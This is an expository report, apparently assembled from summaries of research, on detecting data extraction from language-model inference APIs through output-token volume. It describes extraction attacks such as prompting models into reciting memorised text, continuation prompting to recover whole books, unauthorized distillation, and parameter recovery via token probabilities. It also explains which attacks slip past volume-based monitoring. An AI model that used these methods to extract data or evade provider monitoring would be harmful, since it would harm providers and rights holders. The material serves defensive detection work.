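# Output-volume anomalies as a signal of data extraction from machine-learning inference APIs

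## How an inference API meters its output, and what can be extracted through it

An inference API is a service that runs a machine-learning model on a customer's input and sends back the result without handing over the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon sell access to language models this way. A customer's program sends a prompt, the model generates a reply, and the company charges for both by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one. The company counts these tokens for billing, so it has a running record of how much text each customer has sent and received.

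Security teams also use that record to look for signs of data extraction. Some people query a model to recover text it memorised in training, or to collect hundreds of thousands of its answers to train a model of their own. Both require a lot of output, so security teams look for output-volume anomalies: single responses, or hourly or daily totals, that are far larger than usual for that customer or far larger than the prompts behind them.

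### One request and its log entry

The support article *How do I check the number of tokens*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, shows the full log entry for one small request to Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models. The user typed "Good morning." and the model replied with a greeting and an offer of help. The entry contains most of the information a detector could use.

| Field | Value for this request |
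|---|---|
| Identity | the role "MyRole" in one AWS account |
| Model | Amazon Nova Pro |
| Time | 31 March 2025, 21:34:03 UTC |
| Input tokens | 3 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 read, 0 written |
| Output tokens | 29 |
| Reasoning tokens | no such field |
| Output limit | 512 tokens |
| Stop reason | the model finished its turn |

The identity is the key, user, account or organisation to which the log attributes a request. In Bedrock's logs, it is the role that made the call, so if a company runs a chatbot for ten thousand people through one role, the log shows one very busy caller. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, callers can attach their own tags to each request, such as a team name, and Bedrock fills in every other field. The same page gives a short query that adds up input and output tokens for each identity and sorts the callers by input.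 The query could form part of a volume detector, though someone looking for extraction would sort by output instead.

This log belongs to the AWS customer, and AWS leaves it off by default. A company that never switched it on has no entries to examine after an incident, though AWS must still count tokens for the bill. Other providers give customers totals instead. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports tokens by the minute, hour or day, and an administrator can filter them by API key, workspace and model. Each minute, hour or day is a window, the period over which a detector computes its statistics. Totals lose detail because a million output tokens in a day could be ten thousand short replies or a hundred very long ones.

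Cached input is prompt text that the provider has already processed and stored, so that it can charge less when the text is used again. It still counts as input. Reasoning tokens are the ones a model generates while working towards an answer. OpenAI bills them as output but does not return their text. According to its developer guide, a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, VeitB, a member of OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of a request with 500 tokens of fresh input and 2,000 of cached input. The model generates 3,000 reasoning tokens and a visible answer of 300 tokens. The usage record shows 2,500 input tokens and about 3,300 output tokens, of which the customer receives 300.

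The total output count works for billing, but it is misleading for detecting extraction because here it is eleven times the amount of text that left the service. OpenAI reports reasoning tokens separately, so a detector can subtract them, but only if it is designed to.

The output limit is the most tokens the customer will accept in one response, and the stop reason records why the model stopped. Anthropic distinguishes between responses that ended naturally, hit the limit, or reached a stop sequence, which is a string the customer chose in advance. A long run of responses that all hit the limit could be a sign of extraction, or the limit may have been too low. OpenAI warns that a reasoning model may use up its whole allowance before it produces any visible text, leaving the customer to pay for an empty response. The recorded total can also exceed the limit. According to *Crear un mensaje*,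 the reference page for Anthropic's main endpoint, the limit applies to each call to the model, and one request can involve several calls when it uses tools that run on Anthropic's servers.

In the Bedrock entry, the token counts have their own fields, while the limit and the stop reason are inside the stored copies of the request and the response. The entry omits bodies larger than 100 KB (very roughly 25,000 tokens of English), which AWS puts in separate storage if the customer has set some up. Explaining a high token count therefore takes more work for the longest responses, which matter most for detecting volume anomalies, even though the count itself is easy to get.

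### What people extract

A language model can reproduce some of its training text word for word. Training-data extraction means getting it to do so, and the result might be a passage from a licensed book or somebody's phone number from an old web page. The person doing it usually can't tell beforehand which passages the model has memorised, so they have to generate a large volume of output, much of it ordinary text, to find a few memorised passages.

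Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models, and distilling someone else's is legitimate with the owner's permission. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes distillation without permission. An adversary repeatedly queries a model, collects the answers into a dataset, and uses them as labels to train a separate model that mimics the original. Almost every answer is useful to the adversary. Each is also the kind of answer the model is supposed to produce, so distillation is much harder to recognise from a single exchange than a model reciting a stranger's address.

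Detection rules often also cover private data in an application's context. The context is all the text a model receives when it generates a reply: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the application has fetched. An outsider may manipulate a customer-service assistant into repeating parts of its context, or may use a stolen key to query an application that has a company's files attached. This kind of extraction does not depend on memorisation, because the model copies text that the application has just supplied.

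Output volume is a poor guide to leaks of this kind, since a password is only a few tokens long. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) draws on research by the security company Akamai into more than 170 working AI assistants. An assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive information but still reveal its tools, limits and sources of knowledge when asked questions that look harmless individually. Those answers can all be short, so the token count rises noticeably only when an intruder goes on to copy whole documents.

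### How MITRE and OWASP classify extraction

Security products tend to label their alarms with codes from public catalogues, and two catalogues matter here. One is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a list of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit that does research for the US government. Its code for taking information out through a model's ordinary interface is AML.T0024, "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", which has three sub-techniques:

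- *Infer Training Data Membership* (AML.T0024.000) means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- *Invert AI Model* (AML.T0024.001) means reconstructing training data from the confidence scores that some APIs return with their answers.
- *Extract AI Model* (AML.T0024.002) means collecting a model's answers in order to train a copy, which is distillation without permission.

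ATLAS also rates model extraction "Realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents, and the other two techniques only "Feasible".

AML.T0024 is only loosely related to output volume. Membership inference and inversion can both work from scores, so neither has to produce much text. A language model reciting a memorised page, the case people usually have in mind, has no sub-technique of its own under AML.T0024. It falls under the general definition, which covers models leaking private information about their training data. The entries date from 2021, before chat models were in wide use, which probably explains the gap. A vendor who labels a volume alarm AML.T0024 is naming a family of attacks, some of which volume can't detect. MITRE's separate catalogue of defences is not much help so far, because its page for *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* has no artifacts (the files, logs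 or traffic that would connect an attack to a countermeasure) linked to the technique.

The other catalogue comes from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranked lists of software security risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* groups extraction with attacks on a victim's budget because both depend on an application that permits "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". Four of its seven examples concern overload or cost, including "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill. Two concern copying a model through its outputs, and one concerns side-channel attacks on its weights. The entry recommends quotas for each user, throttling, and monitoring for unusual patterns of consumption, which address both cost and copying. Leaks of private data, whether from the model or from the application around it, have a separate entry, "Sensitive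 Information Disclosure".

The 2026 edition moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth place to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing, for example with stolen credentials. It also reports that OWASP no longer considers request limits sufficient and wants controls that account for tokens. The new rank is weak evidence of how common these attacks are, because three-quarters of the weight comes from a practitioner vote and one-quarter from 7,714 recorded incidents, and the entry covers far more than extraction.

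ATLAS lists cost abuse separately from model extraction, as AML.T0034, "Cost Harvesting", and includes requests for extremely long outputs among its methods. An identity whose output jumps a hundredfold might therefore be copying the model or trying to run up someone's bill, and the token counts will look much the same. Knowing who pays can help distinguish the two, because denial of wallet only makes sense with someone else's money, while someone distilling a model may be paying through their own account.

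### Why defenders count tokens, and what the count leaves out

Output volume is an appealing signal largely because the data already exists. A provider that bills by the token has to count tokens, and it can total them without reading anyone's prompts or replies. That matters when the customers are hospitals and law firms, and when some have arranged for the provider not to retain their text. High volume is also hard for an extractor to avoid. Collecting 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each as training material takes 50 million output tokens, however the prompts are worded. An extractor can spread the work over time or over many accounts, but can't reduce the total without ending up with less material.

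A token count measures the quantity of output but not its purpose. A publisher translating its back catalogue, a software company generating test data and a rival harvesting answers can each produce 50 million tokens. The log also doesn't record permission, so licensed and unauthorized distillation leave identical entries.

AWS's *Creating Custom Dashboards for GenAI Telemetry* uses the same fields for a different purpose, finding wasted money. Its query selects requests with more than 2,000 input tokens and fewer than 200 output tokens. The example is a program that sends an 8,000-token product catalogue to get back a three-token label. Reversing both inequalities would select requests with short inputs and long outputs, which is a crude way to search for extraction because it would also flag every customer who asks for a long essay in one line.

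A detector also can't tell much from the prompt about how long the reply should be. OpenAI tells its customers that an input count does not predict the number of output tokens. Detectors therefore usually compare new traffic with a record of past normal behaviour, called the baseline. If an account has received about 200,000 output tokens a day for months and then receives three million, the departure from its baseline is obvious, even though three million might be low for another account.

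Whether such a departure deserves attention depends on three proportions that are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are extraction. The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are extraction.

A hypothetical provider has 10,000 accounts, and 10 of them are extracting data, a base rate of 0.1%. Its detector catches 8 of the 10 and has a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless accounts, so only 8 of roughly 108 alarms are real, a precision of about 7%.

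## How much output each kind of extraction produces

How easily a detector can pick out an account extracting data depends on what the account is extracting. Researchers have recovered most of a novel from a commercial model with about 105,000 output tokens. Another study of books used roughly 810 million output tokens on a single model. Some kinds of extraction need only about one output token per request.

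### Fragments of memorised text

The classic case of very short prompts producing very long responses is now historical. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that a short prompt could make gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, stop responding as a chat assistant and produce long stretches of mostly meaningless text. A small part of that text matched its training data word for word.

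To measure how much of the output was memorised, the researchers compared it with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 37 words, matched exactly. They had found that new articles, apart from direct quotations, shared at most 25 consecutive tokens with older web text, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

In its normal role, the model produced 50 million output tokens, of which 0.02%, or about 10,000, were memorised text. The attack raised the rate 150-fold, to about 3%. For $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest of them over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 responses for personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorised examples in 16.9%.

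The price gives a rough idea of the volume. OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 output tokens for a closely related model, so $200 buys at most 100 million tokens, or about 10,000 for each new passage. If a typical response was 3,000 tokens after a 60-token prompt, the attack would have taken around 33,000 requests, with an output-to-input ratio of 50. That would stand out in almost any measure of output volume. But the attack worked on no other production model the researchers tested, so it is a poor guide to what extraction looks like today.

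The volume was high because the yield, the share of output that is memorised text, was low. The output an extractor needs is the amount of memorised text they want divided by the yield. Extracting a million memorised tokens takes about 33 million output tokens at a yield of 3%, and 5 billion at a yield of 0.02%.

Yields differ widely between models. Nasr and colleagues also generated a billion tokens from each of several downloadable models. Memorised text made up between 0.03% of the output (for the smallest OPT model) and 1.4% (for the larger RedPajama model). At those yields, extracting a million memorised tokens would take between 70 million and 3.2 billion tokens of output. Extraction from a downloaded model would not appear in an API log, but the figures show what yields to expect without a special attack.

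An extractor has to generate even more output because they increasingly get passages they already have. A billion tokens from the model GPT-Neo 6B contained about 590,000 different memorised sequences of 50 tokens. These sequences overlap, so a 60-token passage contains 11 of them. Generating 500 times as much output increased the count only about 50 times, to more than 30 million.

These yields are uncertain. Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150, while their automatic comparison had found 70, so the true yield may have been about twice the measured one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points to an error that can make the count too high. A model can reproduce predictable text without having memorised it, so a fair count needs a comparison with similar text from outside the training data.

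*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are percentages of the training data, not of the output, and a defender can't tell from them how much output someone must generate to extract the memorised sequences.

### Whole books

An extractor who knows which text they want can get a yield far above 3%. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 particular books, plus a newly published one as a control, from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a few words from the start of a book and, if the model complied, sent a long series of requests for the next part. The amount recovered ranged from nothing to almost the entire book.

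The table shows five of these runs. The last column gives the proportion of generated words that matched the book in long, nearly exact passages.

| Book and model | Requests | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output-to-input ratio | Cost | Output matching the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | 28,987,543 | 117,843 | 0.004 | $119.97 | 97% |
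| *Frankenstein*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 374 | 18,044,246 | 94,041 | 0.005 | $55.41 | 95% |
| *The Hobbit*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,000 | 32,472,077 | 250,700 | 0.008 | $134.87 | 40% |
| *Catch-22*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 419 | 22,566,963 | 104,928 | 0.005 | $69.25 | 0.3% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | 207,589 | 104,955 | 0.5 | $2.44 | 80% |

The first run recovered nearly all of the Harry Potter book (Ahmed and colleagues report 95.8% in their text and 92.3% in their detailed results), so the output needed is little more than the length of the book. An account that normally receives 200,000 output tokens a day could complete the run in one day without exceeding its usual total.

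The individual responses were also about as long as ordinary chat answers, so a detector that flags long responses would have missed them. The researchers capped responses at 250 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Harry Potter runs, the average lengths were about 245 and 614 tokens, respectively.

In this run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received almost 250 times as much text as it produced, because each request included the text generated so far. A rule that flags high output-to-input ratios would therefore have ranked the run among the least suspicious traffic on the service.

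Suppose an extractor sends *n* requests, gets a reply of *r* tokens to each, and resends all the earlier replies every time. The second request resends *r* tokens, the third 2*r*, and so on, for a total of *r* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. The output is *r* × *n* tokens, so the ratio of output to input is 2/(*n* − 1), however long the replies are. For 480 requests the ratio is 0.0042, very close to the one in the table. The same calculation gives 28.2 million input tokens, and the short follow-up requests can account for most of the remaining 0.8 million.

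In the Gemini run, the recorded input averaged only about 1,200 tokens per request, so it can't have included the whole text each time. The ratio was more than 100 times higher for the same book and roughly the same output. How a program handles the conversation history can evidently affect the ratio more than what the program is doing.

In a failed attempt to extract *Catch-22*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated nearly 75,000 words, but only 243 of them matched the book in passages long enough to count. The rest could have been anything from paraphrase to invention. The run produced about as many output tokens as the successful Harry Potter run, with a similar ratio, so a provider can't tell from the counts whether anything leaked.

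The table leaves out a preliminary stage for some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to reproduce the Harry Potter book only after 258 variations of the opening request, and GPT-4.1 after 5,179. Each response was limited to 1,000 tokens, so GPT-4.1 could have returned at most 5.2 million tokens at this stage, and probably far fewer because refusals tend to be short. Thousands of nearly identical requests would be a better sign of extraction than the output total. GPT-4.1 then stopped reproducing the text at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words.

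The runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered twelve books and took a total of 6,170 requests, about 356 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens, at a cost of nearly $1,300. A provider would be more likely to notice the input volume or the bill than the output volume.

### Books through fine-tuned models

A second study of books produced a very different pattern of output. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models (trained them further on examples the researchers supplied) to turn plot summaries into full passages of prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books and requested 100 versions of each passage. The original passages were 300 to 500 words long.

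Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, estimated the tokens and money needed to generate 100 versions of each of 81 books with GPT-4o, one of the three models. If each version is 100,000 tokens long, the output totals 810 million tokens. The prompts add roughly 600 million input tokens, over about 2 million requests. The cost would be between $11,500 and $14,400, depending on whether the researchers paid OpenAI's full price or its discounted price for bulk jobs.

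That is about 10 million output tokens per book, nearly 100 times as much as Ahmed and colleagues needed for Harry Potter. But the average response was about 400 tokens, and the ratio was about 1.4. Each exchange would look like someone using a writing assistant, so only the total would stand out. The account would also have a record of the fine-tuning job, whose cost Cooper puts at around $300.

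The amount of memorised text in the 810 million tokens is disputed. Liu and colleagues report that their models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. They count a word as reproduced if it is part of a matching run of at least five words in any of the 100 versions of any passage. Cooper objects that five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37, and that a model can assemble short matches from names and phrases in the summary. Cooper also wants to see the test run on books published after the models were trained, to show how often such matches arise without memorisation.

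The study's figures support much of the objection. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but matches of 50 words or more accounted for only 5.6% of that coverage, or roughly 2.7% of an average book. Counting only these long matches, each book yielded about 2,700 tokens of memorised text from 10 million tokens of output. Some books had much higher coverage. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in long matches.

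The total also reflects the study's purpose, since the researchers took 100 samples of every passage to get a stable measurement. Someone who only wanted the text might stop much sooner, so the estimate of 810 million tokens is for one thorough experiment and is not the minimum for this method.

### Collecting answers to train another model

Distillation doesn't have the yield problem, so the output is roughly the number of training examples times the length of an answer. The table gives total output for three training set sizes and three answer lengths. An answer of 500 tokens is a few paragraphs, 5,000 tokens leaves room for a fair amount of reasoning, and 20,000 tokens is a long attempt at a hard problem. These lengths are assumptions, but they fall within the range OpenAI gives for reasoning tokens.

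| Training examples | 500 tokens each | 5,000 tokens each | 20,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 5 million | 20 million |
| 100,000 | 50 million | 500 million | 2 billion |
| 1 million | 500 million | 5 billion | 20 billion |
| Ratio with 200-token prompts | 2.5 | 25 | 100 |

An extractor who discards bad answers has to generate more output. If they keep only half the answers, the totals in the table double. If they request four answers to each question and keep the best one, the totals quadruple. The ratio of output to input stays the same as long as they send the prompt again for each attempt.

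The smallest training sets are hard to detect from output volume. A thousand examples of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 million tokens, a twentieth of the estimate for the 2023 attack on ChatGPT. At $15 per million output tokens, the full price that Cooper uses for a fine-tuned GPT-4o, they would cost $75, and many businesses presumably spend more than that in a day.

With 100,000 examples, the collection time starts to matter. Collecting them over 30 days takes about 3,300 requests a day, which produce 1.7 million output tokens a day if the answers are short and 17 million if they are 5,000 tokens each. A modest chatbot could produce 1.7 million tokens a day, while 17 million would stand out on a small account but not on a large one.

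A million examples are hard to hide in total output, at least if they all go through one account. At the same price, they would cost $7,500 for short answers and $300,000 for the longest. Real collections can be larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one campaign of over 13 million exchanges, which would be more than 6.5 billion tokens even at 500 tokens per answer.

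Distillers also have a reason to want long answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a comparison that Anthropic released in October 2026. A student model (one trained on another model's output) that learned from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A second student, trained on summaries of the reasoning, scored 71.8%, which means it failed about 44% more tasks than the first.

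This is good evidence that the full reasoning is more useful to a distiller than a summary. Length alone may not explain the difference, because a summary also leaves out particular steps, such as failed attempts and corrections. 许 doesn't say how many tokens each student learned from, so the benefit per token is unknown. A distiller on a fixed budget might do better with more examples and shorter answers.

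Providers have responded by showing less of their models' reasoning. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, suggests that fear of distillation probably led Google to stop showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models. Some extractors try to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. If they succeed, text that would have counted only as reasoning also appears in the visible answer, making it longer than the task would normally require.

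If the API bills for reasoning tokens but doesn't return them, billed output overstates how much text a distiller has collected. After 100,000 requests like the earlier example from OpenAI's forum, the usage record would show 330 million output tokens, but the distiller would have only 30 million tokens of text. A detector that uses billed output will still flag the account, but it will also flag honest customers who ask difficult questions.

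The high ratios in the table depend on short prompts. Someone distilling a model's ability to summarise might send 10,000-token documents and collect 500-token summaries, for a ratio of 0.05. Distilling a coding agent can also produce a low ratio, because an agent works through a task in many steps and usually resends the history at each one. The formula from the book runs then applies, giving a 50-step task a ratio of about 0.04, or less if the agent also reads large files. A distiller could therefore collect the skills that SWE-bench Verified tests at a very low ratio.

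### Extraction with little output

Some extractors only need short outputs, such as those from a classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories like spam and not spam and returns a label or a score. Someone can send a classifier many texts and use the labels to train a copy. If each text has 300 tokens and each label has three, 100,000 examples take 30 million input tokens and only 300,000 output tokens, an output-to-input ratio of 0.01. The product-catalogue program in AWS's example of wasted money also combines long inputs with short outputs. A search for that combination might find this kind of extraction, but a search for long outputs would miss it.

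Membership inference, which checks whether a particular record was in the training data, can produce even less output. One common test measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text they were trained on unusually well. Nasr and colleagues used a version that also accounts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, which helps filter out passages that are predictable just because they are repetitive.

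They used it to sort ChatGPT's output after the attack. At the loosest setting, a little over 30% of the passages it picked out turned up in a manual web search. Someone who already has a record could test it with one request and as little as one output token, if the service returns the necessary probabilities. Testing 10,000 records of 200 tokens each would then take 2 million input tokens but produce only 10,000 output tokens, fewer than a single long reasoning response.

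Token probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed how to recover the final layer of some OpenAI models from the probabilities that the API returned with each token. This cost less than $20 for two older models. The method takes a very large number of requests, but each needs only a token or so of output because the useful information is in the probabilities. OpenAI and Google restricted what their APIs returned after the researchers told them about the method, so this too is mainly of historical interest.

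Copying private documents from an application's context produces more text, but it can't easily produce a high output-to-input ratio because the input includes the document. Copying a 10,000-token contract in full takes at least 10,000 input tokens, so the ratio is at most about 1. If the copy comes out in five parts and each request includes the contract and the earlier parts, the input rises to about 70,000 tokens and the ratio falls to 0.14.

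### Which measurements reveal which kind

Response length is most useful for detecting attacks like the one from 2023 and distillers who collect long reasoning. It can also reveal someone copying a large document at once. The output-to-input ratio adds little in these cases unless the prompts are short, and it is misleading when a program resends its history. Distillation with short answers and book extraction from fine-tuned models are visible only in total output, and only when the collection is large compared with the account's normal use.

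Output volume doesn't help a provider detect label copying, membership inference or parameter recovery. Counting requests or checking which users ask for probabilities would work better. Extracting a single book is nearly as hard to detect from output volume, although the input can be enormous.

In the table, the token counts for the book runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are measurements. The others are estimates based on the assumptions above.

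| Kind of extraction | Requests | Tokens in | Tokens out | Ratio | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised fragments, ChatGPT in 2023 | 33,000 | 2 million | 100 million | 50 | Response length, ratio and total output |
| One book, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 480 | 29 million | 118,000 | 0.004 | Total input only |
| One book, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | 208,000 | 105,000 | 0.5 | Nowhere, on most accounts |
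| 81 books, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 2 million | 600 million | 810 million | 1.4 | Total output |
| Distillation, 100,000 answers of 500 tokens | 100,000 | 20 million | 50 million | 2.5 | Total output |
| Distillation, 100,000 answers of 5,000 tokens | 100,000 | 20 million | 500 million | 25 | Response length, ratio and total output |
| Distillation, 100,000 summaries of long documents | 100,000 | 1 billion | 50 million | 0.05 | Total input and output |
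| One 10,000-token document from the context | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | Response length |
| Labels from a classifier | 100,000 | 30 million | 300,000 | 0.01 | Number of requests |
| Membership inference on 10,000 records | 10,000 | 2 million | 10,000 | 0.005 | Number of requests, if at all |
| Recovery of model parameters | Very many | A short prompt each | About one each | Below 1 | Number of requests |

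## What legitimate traffic looks like, and which workloads resemble extraction

Legitimate customers usually send a model far more text than they get back. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the request log of Chutes, a service that runs both public models and customers' own. In the year to April 2026, Chutes handled 6.12 billion requests from about 315,000 users, totalling 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens. That is an average of about 5,850 tokens in and 412 out per request, an output-to-input ratio of 0.07.

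A distiller who sends short prompts and has a ratio of 2.5 looks very unusual compared with that average, but so do many legitimate customers.

### Typical requests in production

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models, has similar averages. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic up to November 2025. The average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average response from about 150 to 400. Because prompts had grown faster than responses, the ratio of response length to prompt length had fallen from 0.1 to less than 0.07.

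Programming accounts for most of that growth. Its prompts often exceed 20,000 tokens, and its share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to over 50% late in the year.

Much of this work now comes from coding agents, programs that call a model repeatedly as they read files, run commands and edit code. They resend the history with each call, so the input keeps growing while each response stays short. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 357,000 model calls that 43 developers made through the agents Claude Code and Codex. The calls used 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens, an output-to-input ratio of 0.0034. The median response was 252 tokens for Claude and 184 for Codex.

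Larger services have much the same pattern. The median GitHub Copilot call has 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens, according to *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026), which summarizes a study of 13.5 million sessions. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) gives a median of 50,000 to 100,000 input tokens and 200 to 500 output tokens for another production service.

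Agents outside programming also resend their history. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examines four Microsoft 365 services. In the one that does research for office workers, the median input grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call of a session. The application made 89% of the calls without anyone typing a new request.

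The Harry Potter run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 0.004, close to that of these coding agents. A rule that flagged very low ratios to detect book extraction would therefore constantly flag the agents too.

Older traces come from Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to notes by Lockwood, an Azure coding service that suggested the next few words as a programmer typed had a median response of only 13 tokens in November 2023. *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) reports averages of 2,556 input tokens and 23 output tokens for an Azure coding trace. Microsoft released another trace in 2024, covering 10 to 16 May, according to *IA-MoE* (2026). *AGFT* (2025) reports that requests dominated by output made up 1.5% of the 2023 traffic and 0.1% of the 2024 traffic.

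These traces cover a few services over a few days, before reasoning models were in wide use, so they are limited evidence that output-heavy requests are rare enough to flag on sight.

| Traffic | Period | Typical input | Typical output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes, all text requests (Nixon and colleagues) | April 2025 to April 2026 | 5,850 (mean) | 412 (mean) | 0.07 |
| OpenRouter (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Late 2025 | Over 6,000 (mean) | 400 (mean) | Below 0.07 |
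| Claude Code and Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | September 2025 to June 2026 | 154,000 (mean) | 523 (mean) | 0.0034 |
| GitHub Copilot (Vaughan) | Published 2026 | 68,000 (median) | 247 (median) | 0.0036 |
| Azure coding trace (*Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving*) | 2023 or 2024 | 2,556 (mean) | 23 (mean) | 0.009 |

Each ratio here divides one typical figure by another, so it describes a service as a whole, and individual requests can have ratios far above or below it.

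### How long responses get

Average length is a poor guide to how often legitimate responses are very long. In *SnowballCost*, Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured up to 10,000 responses from each of nine public datasets. The table shows six of them, plus Zhu and colleagues' figures for coding agents. The 99th percentile is the length that one response in a hundred exceeds.

| Responses | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99th percentile ÷ median |
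|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 130 | 394 | 588 | 4.5 |
| Chat, ShareGPT-52K | 292 | 922 | 2,464 | 8.4 |
| Chat, WildChat-1M | 120 | 771 | 1,561 | 13 |
| Long-form writing, LongWriter-6K | 232 | 7,573 | 15,036 | 65 |
| Mathematical reasoning, OpenR1-Math-220K | 4,282 | 10,568 | 15,715 | 3.7 |
| Mixed reasoning, OpenThoughts-114K | 5,516 | 15,583 | 22,398 | 4.1 |
| Coding agent calls, Claude | 252 | 1,671 | 6,571 | 26 |
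| Coding agent calls, Codex | 184 | 939 | 3,508 | 19 |

No single limit on response length suits all of these workloads. A limit of 4,000 tokens would flag fewer than one chat response in a thousand, but more than half of the responses in each of the two reasoning datasets shown.

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the shape of these distributions. It examined 3.54 billion requests over four months to 12 models from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. Input lengths had a very long upper tail. Output lengths for most of the ordinary language models closely fitted an exponential distribution. In that distribution, the share of responses longer than *k* times the median is 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so a quarter exceed twice the median and about one in a thousand exceeds ten times the median. The longest tenth of responses contain about a third of all the output.

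A detector that assumes response lengths follow an exponential distribution can badly underestimate how often long responses occur. In WildChat, one response in a hundred is longer than 13 times the median. An exponential distribution with the same median would put the rate at one in 8,192, which is about 80 times too low. The long-form dataset and the coding agents depart from the exponential even further. These distributions are heavy-tailed in the practical sense that extreme values occur far more often than the typical values suggest.

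A single response can distort a total. The longest one in the LMSYS sample had 109,052 tokens, although only one in a thousand exceeded 993. If the other 9,999 averaged 190 tokens, that one response accounted for more than 5% of the sample's output. Long responses have also become easier to produce. Feng and colleagues note that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5 allow 128,000 output tokens in one request, and that Anthropic's service for bulk jobs allows 300,000.

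The same prompt can produce responses of very different lengths. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) shows that the lengths of repeated answers to one prompt often have a heavy tail, with an occasional very long answer that pulls the average far from the usual value. A customer whose program sends an identical request every night may therefore get an unusually long answer.

### What reasoning does to the count

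Reasoning models produce most of the long responses in ordinary traffic. In Alibaba's traffic to DeepSeek-R1, Xiang and colleagues found that reasoning could be four times as long as the answer on average. Difficult questions lead to much longer outputs. Feng and colleagues cite an average of 23,000 tokens per question for a later version of R1 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

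Questions for reasoning models can be short, so the ratio of output to input tokens is very high. In the comparison in *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units*, OpenThoughts questions averaged 246 tokens and responses 11,600, a ratio of 47. A student working through mathematics problems can now produce a ratio close to the estimated 50 for the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, one of the best-known extraction attacks.

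The amount of reasoning also depends on the model. *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) compares several models on the task of making predictions from records of online behaviour. Reasoning made up at most 0.1% of the output of one Claude Sonnet model and 70% to 90% of the output of a Qwen model. If a customer switched from the first to the second and the visible answers stayed the same length, the billed output would be between 3.3 and 10 times as large, with no increase in requests.

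Such changes now affect a large share of traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues found that reasoning models handled a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by the end of the year. Those tokens include prompts, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all output was reasoning.

### Differences between customers and over time

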